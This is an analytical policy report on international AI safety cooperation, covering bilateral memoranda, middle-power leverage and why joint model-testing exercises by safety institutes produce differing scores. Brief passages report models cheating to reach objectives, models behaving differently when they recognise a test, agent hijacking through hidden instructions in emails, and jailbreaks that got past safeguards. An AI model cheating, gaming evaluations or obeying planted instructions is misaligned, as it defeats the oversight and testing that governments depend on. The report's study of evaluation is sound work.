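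This reply is right about enforcement, which any workable global arrangement would have to rely on. But the power to act quickly is useful only to a government that wants to act, and Trump had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax". In aviation, for example, China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The American regulator, which had certified the aircraft, waited until 13 March, by which time dozens of countries had acted.

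Those countries could protect themselves because they controlled their own airspace. Australia has no comparable way to stop an AI agent that arrives over the internet from an American data centre. It therefore depends on the US government more than it would with an aircraft, which strengthens both the practical case for home-state action and the complaint about having no say in it.

The United States is in a similar position with Chinese models. Bessent called some of them "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. Washington cannot regulate the models' developers, so on 16 November it tightened restrictions on the chips they need, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The restrictions have slowed some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Beijing objected on 4 December,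 but it has also proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking. Australia and Canada could not put the same pressure on American developers, because neither makes the advanced chips those developers depend on.

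## The case that control of the models matters more than the form of agreement

A different criticism of the memoranda, which applies equally to a global institution, starts from Australia's and Canada's lack of bargaining power. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the frontier models, and those two countries' governments can decide who else may use them. On this view, a middle power that has nothing those companies or governments need will get little from an agreement, whether bilateral or global.

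In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access, less than two weeks after the company had extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Brookings reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the affected models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. The partner countries had no part in either decision.

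The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* puts the combined American and Chinese share of the world's supercomputing capacity at about 90%. The two countries released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, notes that the companies that build the models hold most of the insight into their strengths and weaknesses. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that private firms, rather than states, are writing the rules. The June cut-off complicates that claim, because Anthropic had to obey a government.

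### Why governments are stuck

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, sets out the obstacles in detail.

The case begins with the United States and China. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it sees no reason to limit them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour. Without some form of inspection, neither government could check that the other was complying with a treaty.

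International institutions are too weak to break this deadlock. The UN generally cannot overrule its members on technology, and because it seeks consensus, it tends to settle for whatever the least willing member will accept. The EU hoped other countries would copy its AI Act, but few have.

Governments also have far less money and expertise than the companies. When Britain announced its institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major labs spend in a week. Regulators therefore rely largely on what developers choose to tell them.

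The last barrier, and the one institutes can do most about, is disagreement about basic facts, such as what a model can do and whose evidence to trust. If the British and Canadian institutes ran the same test on the same model and published matching results, other governments would have some reason to believe them, even if neither institute had any power over the developer.

Part of this diagnosis was soon out of date. In March the paper described discussions on global AI governance as at a standstill, but by September the United States and China were holding talks and had agreed to set up an incident channel. They still had no binding agreement.

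### Why progress may wait for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious for governments and companies to ignore. A financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons or a loss of control over an AI system might have that effect.

Suppose a government sees a 1% chance each year of an AI accident that would cost it $500 billion, an expected loss of $5 billion a year. It will reject international rules that would prevent the accident but cost $20 billion a year. A serious accident abroad could raise its estimate above 4%, at which point the rules would be worth their cost. If earlier technical work had cut that cost to $10 billion a year, an estimate above 2% would be enough. Such work could therefore allow a smaller accident to bring governments to agreement.

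The paper's main success story is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. By its account, banks failed in all the major economies at once, so every government wanted a solution. (This is an overstatement, since no major bank failed in Canada or Australia.) Officials understood how the losses were spreading, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. Tougher rules on bank capital followed. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules but had to live with them.

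WannaCry had more limited effects. In May 2017 this malicious software locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to unlock them. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The new National Cyber Security Centre worked with private companies, mostly through informal contacts, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain. Britain later centralised its response to cyber crises. Internationally, the attack helped clarify which targets states consider off limits, but it produced little new governance because no institution had jurisdiction.

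The paper presents COVID-19 as a warning. The pandemic killed more than 7 million people by official counts, yet it led to few lasting international arrangements for handling the next one. Governments disputed where the virus came from, blamed each other and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate.

These cases are useful for understanding what helps after a crisis, but they cannot show that progress needs one, because all three are crises. The paper's own example of the Kigali Amendment suggests that progress does not. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down a group of refrigerant gases without a sudden disaster forcing them to, using a draft that American officials had prepared years earlier.

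The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 offered an early test of the theory. Fortune (2026) asked that month whether the attack would make policymakers act. By early December it had helped to prompt the Call for Control, but it had not led to binding international rules. Wilkinson and colleagues could explain the lack of rules by pointing out that the harm did not fall on all the major powers and that no international body had the job of responding. But because their theory can explain both action and inaction so easily, it is hard to prove wrong.

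The incident better supports the claim about who controls information. According to another article in Fortune (2026), the public learned of the attack only because the two companies disclosed it. No frontier model policy in force at the time would have required them to tell even a government. So a dangerous failure could occur inside a company and never become the crisis that makes governments act.

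### What governments could prepare

Wilkinson and colleagues describe preparing for a crisis as "second-best", since they would prefer governments to agree beforehand. Their recommendations include:

- **Draft agreements:** Governments would write treaty terms in separate modules, with "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and adopt the modules that fit the emergency.
- **Emergency powers:** Governments would define in advance what triggers these powers, and courts and legislatures would supervise their use. Institutes would get a formal role in the response and the money to perform it.
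- **Technical controls:** Developers would build "circuit breakers" that interrupt dangerous outputs and "kill switches" that shut a system down.
- **Response teams:** Experts from several countries would diagnose an incident together. The Network would host them, and allies that already share intelligence could go first.
- **Communication:** Officials would set up back-channels, rehearse emergencies and prepare to investigate causes jointly, so that governments do not spend the crisis arguing about what happened.

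Middle powers could start on the drafting, the rehearsals and the response teams straight away. The technical controls are harder because they depend on the developers, and according to the paper, governments cannot compel them. A kill switch would also be of little use for an open-weight model, because anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model and could remove the switch from their own copy.

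### What middle powers can bargain with

If access depends on the leading companies and their governments, middle powers need something to offer or withhold. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (first published February 2026) describes four strategies. The paper is mainly about national control over AI, but assets that serve that purpose could also help a government get access to models for testing.

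| Strategy | What the country bargains with | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialise** | A part of the supply chain that others cannot easily replace | The Netherlands, home of the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Needs heavy investment and a correct guess about which parts will matter |
| **Align** | Money, energy or location, offered to one superpower | The United Arab Emirates, which secured a large OpenAI data centre project | The superpower's priorities may change |
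| **Share** | Pooled computing, common rules and joint purchasing | The European Union | Members must trust each other and keep to joint decisions |
| **Hedge** | The ability to switch suppliers | Japan, which combines American services with its own models | Costly, technically demanding and likely to make every supplier suspicious |

A place in the chip supply chain is probably the strongest of these assets. Winter-Levy considers such chokepoints valuable in almost every future. They matter most if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives, because Washington would then have the most reason to restrict access.

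Brookings is more cautious. It notes that American companies depend on lithography machines, wafers and memory chips from Europe, Japan and South Korea, but warns against using this dependence to apply pressure. It would prefer mutual dependence to encourage restraint on all sides. The two approaches may differ less in practice than they seem to, since customers can worry about losing supplies even if the supplier makes no threat. Washington can also retaliate, because its export rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American technology.

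Britain, Canada, Australia and Norway do not make advanced lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory. The middle powers that make either have not signed any of the five main agreements, so a strategy of using chips as leverage would need different partners.

Canada and Norway have more to offer in energy. Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers their greatest potential leverage, as it could be the main limit on AI by 2030. Canada has clean power, relatively cheap electricity and a climate that makes data centres easier to cool. It could offer a developer sites and power in return for letting Canada's institute test new models, although the developer could take a better offer elsewhere. Britain is in a weaker position because a grid connection takes an average of three years, compared with two in the United States, according to The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of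 America and China*.

Brookings expects more from governments as customers. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 1% of that is €20 billion, twice the public money on offer in the EU's July 2026 tender for AI computing centres. Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to make binding commitments to buy from each other's companies, mainly to build up their own industries. These governments could also promote safety by refusing to buy any model that an institute had not tested.

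Analysts disagree about how much pooled computing can achieve. Reed reports that Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. The Economist thinks a state-backed attempt to catch up with the American models would be doomed. It recommends building local data centres and keeping a credible ability to switch to open-weight models.

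Brookings proposes pooling some computing and major training runs without trying to match the leaders everywhere. It contrasts Airbus, which had a balance sheet and binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association, little capital and no product that one party was responsible for. The AI memoranda are much closer to Gaia-X.

Evaluation skill is the asset most relevant to the memoranda. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that technical credibility gives Britain's institute influence over how frontier systems are governed. That July the British institute had published research finding that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach an objective. Developers may value testers who can find such faults but can still refuse them access, and testers who lose access to the newest models will gradually lose their expertise.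 This weakness became clear when the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold models from British testers.

Evaluation skill gives a government more independence when the model is open-weight. The developer of Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model, had promised to release its weights, which would let British testers examine it without asking anyone's permission. After an accident, other governments would also need someone to explain what had happened, as Britain's cyber centre did during WannaCry.

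### Agreements with nothing behind them

The control argument is strongest for pre-release access. Even a written promise from Anthropic to a foreign government would not have protected that government in June 2026, because the company had to follow the American directive. The argument is much weaker for comparing test methods, training staff or examining open-weight models, because two institutes can do all of these without a developer's permission.

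Countries also need agreements to combine their leverage. If the Netherlands alone asked for testing access in return for chip equipment, Washington could pressure the Dutch government. That would be harder if Japan and South Korea made the same request, but the three countries would first have to agree on what to ask for. Liu (2026) argues that trusted partnerships around complementary strengths can themselves be a source of influence.

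In its February paper, Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to get formal bilateral agreements where possible. These should guarantee access and state when either side may suspend the arrangement. Chatham House also advises these countries to keep enough expertise to evaluate foreign systems themselves. None of the published AI safety texts guarantees access to a model, so the advice is a case for stronger bilateral agreements.

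The 2008 financial crisis shows what a two-country agreement can do when the stronger side has something to give. Foreign banks were short of dollars, so the US Federal Reserve agreed separately with fourteen other central banks to supply them through arrangements called swap lines. It had used similar arrangements after the attacks of September 2001. These agreements worked well because the Fed could create the dollars. But the Fed also chose which central banks to help, and it turned Iceland's down.

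### Do past crises reward preparation?

Supporters of the memoranda can reply that a crisis leaves no time to find the right official or design a test, so governments use whatever they already have. Chernobyl is better evidence for this than any of the paper's three main cases. In 1984 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued non-binding guidelines on how countries should help each other after a nuclear accident, and in 1985 it issued others on reporting accidents that could affect other countries. After the reactor exploded in April 1986, negotiators used the guidelines as the basis for two treaties, which governments adopted that September.

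The guidelines came from an international agency with many members, though, so they are a better precedent for the Network than for a memorandum between two governments. The hotline between Washington and Moscow is closer in form, but the two governments set it up only after the Cuban missile crisis had been resolved.

COVID-19 is a serious counterexample. The International Health Regulations of 2005 already required nearly every state to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. These rules had more legal force than any of the memoranda, but governments still improvised. Scientists did better. They posted the virus's genome online in January 2020, and vaccine designers began work within days.

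Preparation also helps only if people act on it. Microsoft had released a fix for the vulnerability two months before the WannaCry attack, but many organisations had not installed it. A Canadian warning about a dangerous model would also be useless if Australian officials did nothing about it.

Preparation seems to speed up a response that governments already want but does little to make reluctant governments cooperate. For an AI emergency, two institutes would need a contact available at night, an agreed threshold for issuing a warning and permission to share sensitive results. The Australia–Canada memorandum provides for named officials but not for the rest, though the two departments could add a warning procedure to their workplan without US consent.

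## Are testing methods drifting apart?

The published evidence is not yet enough to tell whether testing methods are drifting apart. Measuring drift would take at least two rounds in which several institutes ran the same test separately. The clearest published comparison of that kind comes from a single round in November 2024, before governments signed any of the 2026 agreements. The three participating institutes got different scores, mostly for mundane reasons that their engineers could identify and sometimes fix. Since then, the Network's members have moved closer on methods, while the laws surrounding the tests have become less alike.

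### How one model gets two scores

If the British and Canadian institutes both want to test a new model for hacking ability, they first need to be sure that they have the same model. Developers can update a model without renaming it, and companies that host open-weight models sometimes compress them to save money, which can make them less capable. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore recommends recording the exact version and which company hosted it.

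The testers then decide what to tell the model. One team may give a bare instruction, while the other adds worked examples and asks for step-by-step reasoning. Evaluators call the search for conditions that bring out a model's abilities "elicitation". The teams may also provide different tools, such as a command line, or set different limits on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A model fails a task if it reaches the token limit before finishing.

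The number of attempts matters because models are inconsistent. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), testers gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks. One model solved 49% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other did so for 57%, so a single attempt at about half the tasks could have either succeeded or failed.

Language can distort a result in less obvious ways. When the Canadian institute tested AI agents in Farsi, one model seemed better at protecting sensitive information than it was in English. The institute suspected that the model was worse at following instructions and using tools in Farsi, so it often failed to finish the harmful tasks. The institute expected the model to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

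Finally, testers have to decide what counts as a pass. When an agent started work on a malicious request and then stopped to ask the user a question, human markers in the same exercise rated its behaviour unsafe because it had partly complied. Some of the AI models used as judges rated it safe because it had not finished the task.

These differences can also cancel out. Suppose two institutes test the same model on 100 hacking tasks. The Canadians use a plain prompt, and the model solves 40. The British spend a week improving the prompt, which adds ten solved tasks, and double the token budget, which adds five more. But their scoring software accepts answers in only one format and wrongly rejects a fifth of the 55 correct ones. Canada reports 40% and Britain 44%, so the results look consistent even though the model did much better in the British test. If the British then fix their software,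 the gap grows from four points to 15 without any change in the model. Two institutes can therefore report close scores while using different methods, and the gap can grow without their methods drifting apart.

### Three institutes and one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint testing exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in October and November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives each institute's scores on two public tests. The scores are still useful for comparing the testers, though they are outdated as measures of AI and the Network acknowledged at the time that the tests were probably too easy.

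| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, before joint debugging | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School maths, after joint debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

On the maths test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Singaporeans and Americans used the same examples, yet their scores were 6.5 points apart. The engineers exchanged code, reviewed the transcripts together, and traced the gap to token limits and to the software that picks the final answer out of the model's text. A model can solve a problem correctly and still lose the mark if the limit cuts it off before it states the answer, or if the software picks out the wrong number. Once the teams aligned those settings, the gap between Singapore and the US shrank to 0.2 points.

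The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one. The margins of error were 0.6 and 0.5 points, so the gap is close to the limit of what chance could explain. The British team also seems to have used different worked examples.

On the reading test, which includes questions the text doesn't answer, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the Singaporean team added four examples. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time tuning detailed instructions. The American team's score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's.

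The maths gap was mostly an accident, and it nearly vanished once the engineers could see each other's work. The reading gap came from a decision about how much effort to put into getting the best performance from the model, so sharing code would explain the gap without closing it. To close it, the institutes would first have to agree whether to measure how well the model reads when an ordinary user asks it something or how well it can read at its best. For dangerous abilities, it is usually better to measure the model at its best, because a determined attacker will also work on the prompt.

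This kind of cooperation is simpler with one open model and some easy public tests. Nobody needed a developer's permission, and the engineers could share every transcript. If the model had been unreleased and the test had covered weapons knowledge, they might have seen the 6.5-point gap but been unable to exchange the logs that explained it.

### Bigger exercises, fewer comparisons

The second exercise, in early 2025, compared safeguards across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The other members helped translate more than 6,000 prompts and marked the answers. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules).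 Safeguards were mostly a little weaker in other languages than in English, and all stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest.

Australia reran the Mandarin tests and Japan reran the Japanese ones, with the same settings but slightly different hosting. The reruns were a useful check on whether hosting affects scores, but they were narrower than the 2024 comparison because the rest of the method stayed the same.

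The Network's third exercise, published in July 2025, moved on to AI agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent could pass a task by, for example, refusing a malicious request. The average pass rate was about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one.

The marking results are more worrying for anyone who wants comparable tests. Two AI judges assessed the same runs as the human markers. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Two institutes that used different judges could therefore report quite different safety levels from identical transcripts. The exercise's write-up also has two English pass rates for the larger model, 57.1% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French one, possibly because the two teams treated unclassifiable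 answers differently.

Britain led the other strand, on hacking. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the three members that ran these evaluations were its AI Office, Britain and Australia. They started from a common set-up, with ten attempts at each of 119 tasks and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then varied one setting at a time.

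The choice of task set mattered most. With the same basic prompt, one model solved about 68% of the tasks in one set and 11% in the other. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, and doubling the token budget added almost no successes. These results are reassuring after the reading scores of 2024, but they come from two open models that could not do most of the harder tasks however much help they got. Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit could hide a stronger model's abilities.

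The testers also found faults in the tasks. One task gave the model the wrong name for a file it had to open, which caused four failures in ten attempts. Signs of technical trouble appeared in 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's. An institute that repaired such tasks would record a higher score than a partner that did not. The write-up also contradicts itself, since its detailed results show one model getting worse as testers increased the randomness of its answers, but its closing advice attributes this to the other model.

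The published hacking results do not compare scores between institutes. They show which settings matter, but not whether British, European and Australian testers would agree if each designed the test alone. The Network learned less about this from its third exercise than from its first. The United States co-led the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the second or third, although the hacking strand used an American version of one of its two test sets.

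In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) still counted only three published joint exercises in November 2026. They examined each of the ten members' roles in these exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya went from marking answers to writing ten fraud tasks, but they found no record of it running a model.

Singapore's scoring problem came to light because two other teams had run the same test and got different results. A country that only supplies tasks and marks transcripts cannot check results this way. So when several governments in the Network agree, they may all be relying on one team's work.

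### The guidance of July 2026

The Network finished its first best practice document around the time of its meeting in Seoul, the AI Security Institute announced. Much of the advice addresses the problems of 2024. Evaluators comparing models should always score answers the same way, which would deal with the maths gap. They may vary the prompts to get each model's best performance, but should document what they tried and why, so that a reader could at least understand the reading gap.

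The document also includes advice to keep testers from fooling themselves. Someone who adjusts a prompt until the model does well on 100 questions has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. The Network suggests exploring with a handful of items, tuning on 70–80% of the set and keeping the rest for the final score. It also recommends reporting margins of error, checking AI judges against human ones and reading transcripts for signs of cheating. If the British team in the example above had kept full logs, an outsider could have found the 11 correct answers that its software rejected.

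But the guidance covers only tests that software marks automatically, and it assumes that evaluators use tests somebody else has built. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, and the interpretation of results. A government deciding whether a new model is dangerous would probably need most of these.

Within that scope, the Network also left open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize and whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. Nobody knows how to measure whether a model has noticed that it is being tested when its answers give no sign of it.

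Individual members have since answered related questions themselves. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute recommends explaining aims and methods as fully as possible but withholding dangerous details, such as data on biological weapons. The French institute advises starting from the decision the test will inform. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers testing whole applications. UK AISI reported after the Network's December 2025 meeting in San Diego that members agreed evaluators should test whole applications but had not settled how. The Network's next guidance is to focus on agents.

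No member has to follow the recommendations. They say what evaluators "should" do, address outside testers more than the institutes themselves, and carry no reporting requirements or penalties. Even so, ten governments putting their names to one text is a real step towards common methods. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) passed the text on to Australian evaluators within weeks.

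The US administration rejects global AI governance but has helped write this document, the closest thing to a global testing manual. Much of the starting text was American, since the document builds on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. In February, CAISI (2026), the American testing centre, said that the Network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts and that it would keep advocating US interests in the Network.

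### Shared methods under different laws

A shared method, a shared standard and a shared legal duty are easy to confuse, but drink-driving law shows the difference. Police forces share a method if they take breath samples in the same way, and a standard if their devices meet the same technical specification. Their legal limits can still differ. After Scotland lowered its limit in 2014, a driver with 60 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood was breaking the law in Edinburgh but not in London. This difference in law did not mean that breath-testing methods were diverging.

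*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* notes that the EU, China and the United States regulate AI differently, although experts in many places increasingly agree that current evaluations are inadequate.

The sharpest legal contrast inside the Network is between the EU and Britain. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand access and run its own tests. Under the Act's timetable, it gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

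Testing is voluntary in Britain, so developers can legally refuse it. The British institute does the testing itself, whereas EU law makes developers responsible for testing.

The EU and British systems can still use the same test. A developer could run a hacking evaluation because the EU requires one, then let British testers repeat it for a second opinion. The joint hacking exercise is the best evidence that this works, because the EU's AI Office and the British institute ran it using the same set-up only weeks before the EU duties began.

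The EU's law might give the Network's voluntary guidance some legal weight. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which the Network's document cites. The code requires evaluations to be reproducible and their results to hold both within the test and outside it. If the Commission and a developer disagreed about what "state of the art" means, a text that ten governments had endorsed would be useful evidence. It would not be binding, and its value would be limited because it does not cover agents, but a company that ignored it would need to explain why.

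### What the standards bodies are doing

Formal standards could eventually connect these systems. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC has been writing a series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, which includes an overview and parts on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and on systems that generate text. The committee's better-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, so a company could be certified under it without showing that any particular model is safe.

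Governments are trying to influence this work early. In 2025 NIST began preparing "zero drafts", texts meant to give standards committees a head start, and chose testing as one of the subjects. The five national standards bodies that signed a memorandum in June 2026 plan to send joint drafts to the same committee. Canada's agreements with the UK and Australia include promises of "interoperable standards" that could support that effort, although neither text specifies a standard or a committee.

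The EU's own standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, have concentrated on what the AI Act calls high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. They missed their original 2025 deadline. For the most capable general-purpose models, the code of practice has been used in place of a European standard, which might come later.

An international standard often takes about three years to write, far longer than a hacking test is likely to stay useful. Standards are therefore poorly suited to specifying test tasks, but more promising for things that change slowly, such as what a report must contain, how to express uncertainty and how to record a model's version.

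International standards are voluntary, but they can gain force through trade law. World Trade Organization rules require governments, with some exceptions, to base technical regulations for goods on relevant international standards. It is unclear whether these rules would cover an AI model that a company offers over the internet.

### What it takes to accept another country's tests

The OECD's system for chemicals shows how much further governments would have to go to rely on each other's results. Since 1981, a binding OECD decision has required member countries to accept safety data on a chemical from any other member if the laboratory followed two sets of rules. The OECD's test guidelines set out how to do each study, such as a test of whether a substance harms fish. Its principles of good laboratory practice cover staff, equipment, records and quality checks.

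The second set exists because even a correct method gives unreliable results if the laboratory is careless or dishonest. In the 1970s American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which had run safety studies on many pesticides and drugs, had falsified some of its results. Under the OECD system, each country inspects its own laboratories, and inspectors from other countries periodically review the quality of those inspections. Some countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have joined on the same terms.

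A government has to accept the data but can draw its own conclusion. One country can approve a pesticide and another can ban it based on the same study. This is attractive for AI because Britain and the EU could share test results without agreeing on how much risk to tolerate.

The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year, about double its 2010 estimate of roughly €150 million. Most of the savings come from companies not having to repeat tests, so a similar system for AI is unlikely to save as much while few governments require AI tests.

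As of December 2026, the Network's guidance contained an early version of rules on AI testing methods, and there were a few recommendations on record-keeping. Testing bodies were not subject to a common inspection system, and no one was required to accept anyone else's data.

Copying the chemical system for AI would also raise new problems. A developer may change a model after it is tested, whereas a chemical substance stays the same. The OECD can publish its test guidelines because doing so does not change how a pesticide performs, but an AI developer could train a model on published tasks, deliberately or by accident. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Governments would therefore have to accept results from partly secret tests, which makes trusted inspectors more important than they are for chemicals. Two institutes that already exchange staff might find it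 easier to arrange such inspections than ten would. This is one of the better arguments for starting with a pair, provided they write inspection rules that others can use.

### Where the differences come from

None of the measured differences can be traced to the memoranda. The 2024 maths gap came from software and the reading gap came from choices about prompts, and both predate the four agreements of 2026. Britain and the United States had already signed a memorandum that aimed for a shared approach to evaluations, yet their reading scores were the furthest apart. But they varied their prompts deliberately, so this is weak evidence that the memorandum had failed and no evidence that it had made their testing methods diverge.

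The legal divergence is growing, but it comes from domestic politics, so ending all five agreements would not reduce it. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and Britain chose voluntary testing when it set up its institute in 2023.

So far, this counts against the critics who expected separate agreements to produce incompatible tests. The 45 bilateral protocols remain hypothetical, and most of the visible work on common methods has happened in the Network. This only modestly supports the memoranda's defenders, who would need to show that the agreements contributed to that work.

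The memoranda could still cause divergence that outsiders cannot see. If Britain and Canada improve a test using findings they share through Five Eyes channels, Japan and France may keep using the old one without knowing it is flawed. So far this is only a possibility, but it is more plausible than governments deliberately writing rival standards.

The Network could check whether methods are drifting apart by repeating its 2024 exercise with all ten members. Each institute would test the same open-weight model in its own way and publish its score before anyone compared code. If the scores from Britain, Canada and Australia were close to each other but far from those of Japan, France and Kenya, the cause could be the bilateral agreements or the three countries' long history of working together. To tell which, the institutes would need to look at which methods the partners had adopted since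 2026.

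## What have the memoranda delivered?

The clearest results from the five agreements are two reports that the US and British institutes published in late 2024 on unreleased American models. The 2026 agreements are harder to judge, partly because they are new. In early December 2026, the Australia–Canada memorandum was about nine months old, the Australia–UK memorandum about six months, the renewed UK–Canada partnership less than eight weeks, and the UK–Norway statement three weeks.

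That autumn, the British institute reportedly lost early access to some American models for several weeks, the most serious test of such agreements so far.

### The joint tests of 2024

The US–UK memorandum had a visible result within three months. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it gave the model to the British institute for testing. The British institute shared its results with the American institute, and Anthropic said publicly that this was done under the memorandum. The American institute did not yet have its own access agreement with Anthropic, so it was learning about the American company's model through the British institute.

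*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that in August 2024 both companies signed non-binding memoranda giving the institute access to their models before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart when giving the companies feedback.

The two institutes then tested two models together. The first was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The institutes' report, published on 19 November, covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards held. Their report on the second model, OpenAI's o1, followed on 18 December and covered the same areas except safeguards. Both reports became public only after the models were released.

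"Joint" meant less than one might expect. Each institute mostly ran its own tests, and the two put their results side by side. On hacking, the results were:

| Model | US test: new model | US test: best comparison model | UK test: new model | UK test: best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

Both times, the institutes' results differed on whether the new model was better at hacking. In the American test, which used 40 public tasks, Claude trailed by one task and o1 led by four. In the British test, Claude was ahead and o1 was behind. The British figures are for "apprentice" tasks, an easier tier in a mostly private set. The results could differ without either institute having made a mistake. But a minister who had seen only one institute's figures would have been too confident about which model was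 more capable, and publishing both together guarded against that.

The safeguard results for Claude were easier to interpret. The American testers tried public jailbreaks and got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The British testers also got past them routinely. Both teams found the same weakness using their own methods, which makes the finding more convincing than if only one team had reported it.

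The memorandum included a plan for at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The Network's exercise on Llama 3.1, which both institutes helped to lead that autumn, arguably fulfilled this plan. The tests of Claude and o1 went further because the public could not yet use either model. But the memorandum was probably only partly responsible for these results, since the companies supplied the access and either institute could have tested the models and published alone.

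The agreement more plausibly led to some joint research from the same winter. In January 2025 the American institute described work with British testers on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. The existing public test had made the upgraded Claude look far safer than it was. The test's strongest attack worked 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest new attack.

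Useful work continued after the Trump administration overhauled the American institute in June 2025. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary projects that autumn in which both institutes helped OpenAI and Anthropic strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI said the American testers found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that it fixed them within one business day. It also received more than a dozen reports from the British institute on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. This is good evidence that government testers can make products safer, but only weak evidence that the memorandum helped, because each institute could have done the same work through its own arrangement with OpenAI.

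### Looking for results from the 2026 agreements

The Australia–Canada workplan should be the easiest promise to check. It was due by 18 August or 1 September 2026, depending on the unpublished date of the last signature. The March announcements came too early to show whether the two departments met that deadline. Even if the departments finished the plan on time, they may not have acted on it.

A question in either parliament would be an easy way to find out. Officials could confirm the date of the last signature and whether a plan exists without disclosing its contents. Both countries also have freedom-of-information laws, although officials could withhold passages that might harm relations with the other government.

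The memorandum also provides for staff exchanges and joint studies, which are less likely to stay secret because engineers tend to mention secondments and researchers like to publish. But confidentiality clauses cover much of what the institutes might tell each other, and the most useful exchange might be a phone call about a flaw that nobody wants to make public.

Suppose an observer thinks Australia and Canada are equally likely to be cooperating usefully or hardly at all. Suppose also that useful cooperation has only a 30% chance of leaving a public trace within nine months, and that minimal cooperation has no chance of leaving one. If a complete search then finds nothing, the observer should lower the estimate of useful cooperation only slightly, from 50% to about 41%. Finding nothing would be much stronger evidence after three years, or if the governments had promised to publish.

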